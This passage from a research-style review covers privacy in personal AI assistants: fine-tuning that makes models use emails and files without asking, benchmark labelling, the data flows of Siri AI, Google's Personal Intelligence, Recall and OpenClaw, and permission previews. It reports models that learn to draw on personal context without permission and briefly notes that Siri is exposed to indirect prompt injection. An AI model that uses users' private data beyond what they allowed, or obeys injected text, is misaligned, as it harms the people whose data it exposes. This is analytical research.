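Ordinary fine-tuning can have the opposite effect, even when the training data contains no privacy violations. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,000 office requests, such as scheduling a meeting, each with two equally useful replies. In one reply, the assistant used whatever it found in emails and files without asking, and in the other it asked permission first. They fine-tuned copies of six models on each set of replies.

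The models that learned to help without asking lost an average of 70% of their accuracy on PrivacyLens and 15% on CIMemories. GPT-4o-mini lost 98% on PrivacyLens. The models that learned to ask lost less than 1.5%, so the losses came from what the models learned from the examples, not from fine-tuning itself.

Real datasets caused smaller losses. The table shows the loss of accuracy on PrivacyLens after fine-tuning two models on different kinds of data.

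| Training data | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic conversations | 24% | 20% |
| The same, with users' demographic details added | 33% | 22% |
| Customer support | 17% | 19% |
| Code that prints its internal variables | 20% | 19% |

Training on school maths problems caused almost no loss. After training on the empathetic and customer-support conversations, the models' scores on a standard safety test changed by at most 2%, and their common-sense reasoning didn't get worse. A developer who ran only the usual tests would miss the problem.

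Personal adapters may carry the same risk. The examples that did the most damage tended to be first-person accounts of feelings and experiences, with a sympathetic assistant, and an adapter trained on someone's private conversations would be trained on many of these. An agent like Coco, which can train an adapter on the offers its user accepts, may also learn that using personal context without asking is welcome. Goel, Emde and colleagues fine-tuned models on many people's data, so the effect of one person's records is still unknown. The KAIST researchers didn't check whether later personal training would undo their improvement. Developers should test this before using both kinds of training on the same phone.

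Developers can reduce the damage by filtering the empathetic conversations. Removing the worst 10% cut GPT-4o-mini's loss from 24% to 15%. Developers could also keep the user model in written notes instead of weights. The researchers found no significant loss of privacy when they put up to 256 examples of the overeager assistant in the prompt without training the model on them.

### Who sets the labels

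All these results depend on somebody's view of what is appropriate, and in most of the tests that view came from a language model.

| Test | Source of the labels | Judge of the messages |
|---|---|---|
| CIMemories | GPT-5, playing people with three attitudes to privacy | DeepSeek-R1 |
| HEAMS | An existing synthetic dataset | GPT-4o-mini |
| AgentCIScope | A language model in similar roles, with a check against privacy laws and policies | GPT-5.4 |
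| PrivacyFlow | Language models that wrote the scenarios | Language models |
| PrivacyAlign | 599 people | GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, guided by those people's notes |

Mireshghallah and colleagues kept a label only if GPT-5 gave the same answer in all three roles, which ranged from a person who guards their privacy closely to one who barely cares. This makes the violations they count fairly clear-cut, but it leaves out more than a third of the facts in a typical task. People would probably disagree about whether to share those facts, such as a health problem that might persuade a landlord to change the taps. Guo and colleagues also required agreement among the three roles, and they report that people largely agreed with their labels and their judge. Goel, Lavoie and colleagues did not check their labels or judge against human opinion.

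The 599 people in PrivacyAlign often disagreed with one another. Two people gave the same answer about whether a response leaked something 78% of the time, and about whether it omitted something 76% of the time. These figures look similar, but people marked only 16.5% of responses as omitting something. Two people who marked responses at random at that rate would agree 0.165² + 0.835² = 72% of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

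κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.56 for leaks and only 0.12 for omissions, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The participants had not seen the agent's files, so they could usually spot an omission only if the other response included the missing detail. The omission rates in these tests are therefore less reliable than the leak rates.

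AI judges disagreed with each other too. When Tamber and colleagues had four leading models judge the same responses, the average kappa between them was 0.47 for leaks and 0.25 for omissions. It rose to 0.71 and 0.44 when the judges could read people's notes on other responses to the same scenario. Some of that rise may reflect that all the judges had read the same notes, so the researchers carefully labelled 30 scenarios themselves. When the judges had notes on a different response, their agreement with these labels about leaks rose from 0.45 to 0.54, so the notes did make them somewhat more accurate. The participants' majority view agreed with the labels more closely, at 0.62.

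Even the PrivacyAlign participants judged disclosures about fictional people. None of these tests asked real users which of their own facts an agent should share, so an agent trained on the resulting labels might withhold a diagnosis that its user wanted the landlord to know.

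## Deployed systems and user surveys

Apple, Google and Microsoft now offer products that read users' messages, photos and screens, and the companies' technical documents describe where that data goes. Outside researchers have checked some of these descriptions but have done much less research on what users believe they have agreed to.

### Where five products send personal data

Apple announced Siri AI in June 2026 and planned to release it as a beta later that year. Apple (2026) describes an assistant that finds facts in a user's messages, emails and photos, answers questions about what's on the screen, and takes actions inside apps. The index it searches stays on the device. Requests too complex for the device go to Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple designed so that its own staff can't read the data they process.

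Stan (2026), in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*, describes Apple's design as having three tiers, which appear to be the phone, servers with Apple's own chips, and servers in Google's data centres. Apple built its new models with technology from Google's Gemini. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the most demanding work, including "agentic tool-use and complex reasoning", goes to Google's data centres. A search for a flat that draws on years of messages would presumably count as demanding, so the tasks that use the most personal context may be the ones sent off the phone.

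Most of the data that Google's Personal Intelligence uses is already on the company's servers. It lets Gemini search a user's Gmail, photos, past chats, and Search and YouTube history (Venkatachary, 2026, *Building Personal Intelligence*). The emails and photos alone often far exceed the million tokens the model can read at once, so the software selects and condenses what seems relevant. Users choose which services to connect, and all connections are off by default. Google doesn't train its models directly on the inbox or photo library, but it does train on prompts, responses, and the "summaries, excerpts and inferences" used to produce answers. A sentence from a private email could therefore enter the training data if Gemini used it in a reply.

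Gemini Intelligence brings similar abilities to Android phones. According to Google's *Android’s Agentic Future*, Gemini can operate apps and fill in forms, but only in apps the user has allowed, and Google designed it to ask before buying anything. Another feature, Magic Cue, offers help unprompted. Google processes the data for these offers in protected parts of the phone or in Private AI Compute, its counterpart to Apple's private servers. Many of the other features use the same infrastructure as Google's existing products, so the protection depends on the feature. Few users are likely to know which protection applies.

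Microsoft's Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds, keeps all its data on the computer, and lets the user search the screenshots in ordinary language. It doesn't act on the user's behalf, but it collects much the same record as the agents that Shaikh and Shao and their colleagues built.

OpenClaw, a self-hosted assistant, stores its memory on a machine its owner controls, but the language model may run elsewhere. Guo and colleagues tested OpenClaw with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which run on remote servers, so whatever OpenClaw put in the prompt left the owner's machine.

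| Product | What it reads | Where it processes data | What the user can see or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siri AI | Messages, emails, photos, the screen, some other apps | Phone, Apple's servers, Google's data centres | Past conversations, in the Siri app |
| Personal Intelligence | Gmail, photos, past chats, Search and YouTube history | Google's servers | Which services are connected; the user can correct Gemini in a chat |
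| Gemini Intelligence on Android | Apps the user allows, forms, activity on the phone | Phone and Google's servers | Tasks in progress; Google plans a list of apps used in the past 24 hours |
| Recall | Pictures of the screen | The user's PC | All saved pictures, which the user can delete |
| OpenClaw | Whatever the owner connects | The owner's machine, and servers if the model runs there | The stored files |

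A user who saw a list of the apps an assistant had opened would know that it had read their messages, but not that it had concluded they were short of money in January. Jarin and colleagues found that memory pages can be incomplete too.

### How a private server handles a request

Encryption protects a message on its way to a server, but a model has to read the message to answer it. Private servers are an attempt to let the model read it without letting the company do so. They rely on attestation, in which a security chip in the server signs a statement of exactly which software the server is running. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which set out the design in 2024, describes roughly these steps:

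1. The phone asks for servers that can run a particular model. It sends a single-use credential that proves the request is legitimate without identifying the user. Another company relays the request, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
2. Apple's system offers a small group of servers. Since it doesn't know who is asking, it can't steer a chosen person towards a server that somebody has tampered with.
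3. The phone checks each server's certificate and compares its signed statement with a public log of approved software. If they don't match, the phone sends nothing.
4. The phone encrypts the request so that only the servers in that group can read it.
5. A server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data. Staff can't log in to it remotely, and only approved kinds of measurement can leave it. The server also discards its storage keys whenever it restarts, which makes anything left on its disk unreadable.

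Encrypting each request for only a small group of servers limits the damage from one compromised server. Suppose Apple had 10,000 servers and the phone encrypted each request for ten of them. A single compromised server could then read at most one request in a thousand. The attacker couldn't choose whose requests those were, although the text might include the user's name and address. Someone who sent 1,000 requests would still have about a 63% chance of sending at least one that this server could decrypt.

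*PCC* (2024), a critique by the security firm Trail of Bits, judged Apple's design far better than many existing ones. It added that Apple can keep its promise to retain no data only if the servers just answer requests, because using them to train models would require keeping some of the data.

Apple also promised to publish every version of the software it runs, so that researchers can look for flaws and check that it matches the log. This is much stronger evidence than a privacy policy. However, Apple can take up to 90 days to publish a version after adding it to the log, so phones may trust a version that no outsider has examined. Apple publishes source code for only some of the most security-critical parts, and researchers have to study the rest as compiled code, which is slower.

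### Apple's software in Google's data centres

The newest tier combines Intel processors, Nvidia graphics chips and a Google security chip. Apple says it still controls all the software and keeps a permanent record of every machine. Attestation for parts that could leak data if compromised relies on at least two independent suppliers, so an attacker who corrupts only one supplier shouldn't succeed.

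Apple announced this in June 2026 but was still phasing in some of the protections over the summer. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that an updated security guide would follow later in the year, and that Apple and Google hadn't disclosed which data centre regions were involved. Ernst & Young had examined the controls Apple uses when it sets up private servers, but that audit predates the announcement, as Apple's *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2025) covers only the year to July 2025.

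In June, Sullivan (2026) concluded in *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* that users would largely have to take Apple's word that the new arrangement was secure until the company opened it to inspection. Florian Schaub, a privacy researcher Sullivan interviewed, welcomed Apple's openness but noted that consumers often can't inspect code themselves. They depend on researchers and regulators to do it for them.

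### What users must trust Google to do

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes many of the same protections, including outside relays, anonymous tokens, isolated processors and prompt deletion. The important difference is that an iPhone compares the server's software with a public log, while a phone using Google's system relies on Google to check the server. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (2025), an audit by the security firm NCC Group for Google, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues explain that the phone encrypts its data for a key it already knows. Google's key store will decrypt the data only for a server with a valid token, which another Google system, Borg Prime, issues after checking the server's attestation.

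At launch, Google published fingerprints of its server software. A fingerprint lets an expert confirm that two copies of a program are identical, but it doesn't reveal what the program does. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in a later release.

Ten consultants spent 100 working days on the audit. Their most notable privacy finding was that an attacker might identify a user from the timing of messages through the relay. They rated this hard to exploit, and Google replied that traffic from many users hides the pattern. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the system protects users' data strongly against a rogue employee, but that Google as a whole could still expose it. For example, Google could have Borg Prime issue a false token to a server that copied every request.

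They don't think this is a mistake that better engineering could fix. Methods that process data while it stays encrypted, or divide a calculation among companies so that none sees the whole, can handle only simple tasks. A modern AI model needs millions to billions of times more computation, so whoever builds the hardware can extract the data. Apple has comparable power because its phones trust any software it approves, but altered software would have to appear in the public log, so a company that cheated would be more likely to get caught.

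The audit did not cover the phone apps or the AMD technology that isolates some of Google's servers. The AMD omission matters because Google Cloud's AMD-based private machines had a vulnerability, which the company said in April 2026 it had addressed. In February it had reported another in Intel's equivalent technology, which Apple's newest tier uses. The two notices show that the isolation can fail at a level the user can't see and the assistant's own software can't repair, though they are not evidence that anyone read a user's request.

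Neither on-device storage nor a private server limits what the assistant sends to other people. Sullivan cites the programmer Simon Willison, who describes a "lethal trifecta" of the ability to read private data, take in untrusted text and send information out. The new Siri has all three, which exposes it to indirect prompt injection.

### Getting data out of Recall

Recall does not require users to trust a server, but Microsoft's first version was badly insecure because it kept screenshots in an unencrypted database. In June 2024, the researcher Alexander Hagenah released a tool that extracted them, and Microsoft put the product on hold, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*.

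Microsoft relaunched a redesigned Recall in April 2025. According to Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience*, Recall is off until the user turns it on, encrypts all its screenshots, and asks for a face or fingerprint before it opens. Users can pause it, exclude apps and websites, and limit how long it keeps screenshots. Microsoft can't see the screenshots unless a user attaches them to a feedback report.

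In March 2026 Hagenah reported a way around the new protections. He considers the encryption sound, but Recall has to decrypt the pictures to display them, and the program that displays them has weaker protection than the vault. Malicious software running under the user's account, without administrator rights, could wait for the user to unlock Recall and then collect the contents. He also found that, even without an unlock, such software could delete Recall's data and read some of it.

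Microsoft closed the case on 3 April, saying that this behaviour fits the "current, documented security design of Recall". Software with a user's permissions can usually read that user's files, which supports Microsoft's position. But Microsoft had also written that the design restricts malware from "trying to ride along with a user authentication to steal data", which is close to what Hagenah demonstrated. Microsoft redesigned Recall after the 2024 flaw but didn't accept the 2026 finding as a flaw that needed fixing. Both were demonstrations by a researcher, not thefts from users.

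The episode shows how little encryption helps once malicious software is running on a computer in use. A working agent could be more exposed than Recall, because its records would need to stay open for far longer than when someone occasionally searches for an old web page.

Recall's filters have gaps too. Parts of an excluded website can still appear in a snapshot, for instance in the browser's history. The filter for sensitive information looks for data such as passwords, card numbers and national ID numbers, so it would probably miss a message about painful joints or an overdue loan. Microsoft asks each user of a shared PC to opt in, but it doesn't ask the friends whose messages appear on the screen.

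Simões (2026) reported in *Windows 11 tem novo Recall e desta vez não vai espiar nada* that by October 2026 Microsoft was testing a Recall-like tool that doesn't monitor the screen. TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall* identifies the tool as Context Vault and quotes a hostile reaction in its title. Such reactions suggest that keeping data on the device doesn't satisfy everyone, but people who comment on technology news aren't a representative sample, and some may object to any AI feature.

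### Hosting a personal record

Some people prefer to run the whole system themselves. In an O'Reilly essay, a developer describes three attempts to keep one record that several agents could use. The first, a folder of text files on a laptop, was easy to read and move, but the developer's phone couldn't access it. Putting the record on a web server solved that but made the developer responsible for access controls, backups and security. The third attempt uses Apple's iCloud, which already connects the developer's devices.

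This is one skilled person's experience, but it casts doubt on the idea that hosting an agent at home is automatically safer. Large companies have security teams, which most people lack. The developer's family uses agents every day but, according to the essay, would never manage a folder of files like this one.

According to the essay, users control the record if they can inspect it, see where each item came from, decide which agent may read or change it, and take a copy elsewhere, even if somebody else runs the storage. An agent's observations would enter the record as proposals, which the user could accept or reject directly or through a rule. That would catch some planted memories, but the user would have more decisions to make. The right to take everything elsewhere would also weaken the lock-in that Chandra recommends to companies.

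Most current permissions are cruder than this. Connecting Gmail gives an assistant access to emails from the clinic as well as the letting agent, without specifying what it may use either for. The essay calls this the hard part of the problem. It mentions the note-taking app Bear, which lets users include or exclude notes by tag, as a practical step towards finer control.

### What people think they have permitted

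Finer permissions help only if people understand them. Tonni (2026), in *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You*, examines an editor for rules about what an assistant may do with something it remembers. In the main example, someone has bought a desk to fit a temporary workspace. A rule for this purchase has two settings:

- The assistant may or may not mention the purchase when asked.
- It may use the purchase for no recommendations, for recommendations about the same task, or for recommendations about any task.

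That makes 2 × 3 = 6 possible rules. To confirm a rule, the editor shows one use that the rule allows, such as using the desk to suggest a matching shelf, and one that it blocks, such as concluding that the buyer generally likes pale wood. All six rules block the conclusion about pale wood, so the second example doesn't help the buyer identify the rule, even though it looks reassuring. The buyer still can't tell whether the desk will influence suggestions for a new home.

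Tonni counted how often this happens. The study uses 16 possible requests, and a rule limited to the original task allows 3 of them and blocks 13. Each preview pairs an allowed request with a blocked one, so the editor could show 3 × 13 = 39 different previews. A different rule would have allowed only one of the 13 blocked requests, a recommendation for another task. The other 12 are useless as blocked examples and appear in 36 of the 39 previews, so an editor that picked examples at random would almost always show a useless one.

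Three well-chosen questions are enough to identify the rule: whether the assistant may mention the desk, use it for the same task, and use it for another task. More complicated settings require more questions. In a version with expiry dates and sharing between people, a fixed list needed six questions for a one-off choice and nine for a stated preference.

Tonni then tried a weak preview on 20 classmates and friends. Each chose how far the assistant could use the desk, saw a preview with a useless blocked example, and predicted what would happen when someone asked for a lamp for the workspace and for a bookcase for a new flat. Ten of the 20 got at least one prediction wrong or were unsure. None of those ten said the outcomes matched what they wanted, compared with nine of the other ten.

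The participants did better than chance, since about 15 of 20 people who tossed a coin for each answer would make at least one mistake. They also hurried, taking a median of 41 seconds, and nobody saw a better preview for comparison, so the pilot can't show how common such mistakes are or that a better preview would prevent them. It does show that people can choose a rule and wrongly predict its effect a moment later. Four people expected the assistant to use the purchase when their rule blocked it, and four made the opposite mistake.

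One difficulty is deciding where a task ends. A user who lets an agent use their need for a lift "only for finding a flat" may or may not want it used when choosing a hotel near a viewing. In a test on 24 pairs of requests, only 12 pairs belonged to the same task, but software that compared embeddings matched 23. Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised 11 of the 12 matching pairs and made no false matches. But an AI system had helped write the correct answers, so this result mainly shows that two models agree.

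An agent can ask the user each time instead of following rules set in advance. Tonni cites a 2026 study by Yan in which people's standing rules stopped less overreach by agents than reviewing each action did, because most of the rules only instructed the agent to ask. Tonni also cites a study describing how information people disclosed to assistants, including about disability, spread beyond the setting it was meant for. This could happen to the user with arthritis after telling an agent about the stairs for one search.

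Tonni's pilot covered the purpose of a memory, not where the assistant stored it. Someone could be happy for a phone to hold a record of their illness and still object when the agent uses that record to choose a restaurant. A survey with only the question "Would you share more if the data stayed on your phone?" would miss that distinction. It would also measure only what people say, and the pilot gives some reason to check whether they would recognise the result as what they had agreed to.

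### Mistakes in daily use

Google has published a list of known errors in Personal Intelligence, and several match the laboratory results. The assistant may plan a trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes coffee. It may conclude from a ticket receipt that the user enjoys heavy metal, when the tickets were a present for a brother. It can suggest a steakhouse a week after the user said they don't usually eat steak. It may miss a divorce and propose an anniversary dinner with the former partner.

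Some of these errors come from treating records as a full account of events. Venkatachary notes that the model often treats a purchase or booking as final, even if the user later returned the item or cancelled. An agent looking for flats might take an email confirming a viewing as proof that the user went. More emails wouldn't necessarily correct this, because people don't always write down that they changed their minds.

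Venkatachary doesn't say how often each error on the list occurs. Apple, Google and Microsoft don't report in their product documents whether people who use these assistants make better decisions, save money or have fewer regrets. Google asks users for feedback to help it find mistakes. That should work well for errors users notice at once, such as a suggested dinner with a former partner. It would probably miss advice that turns out badly only months later, such as a recommendation to sign a lease the user can't afford.
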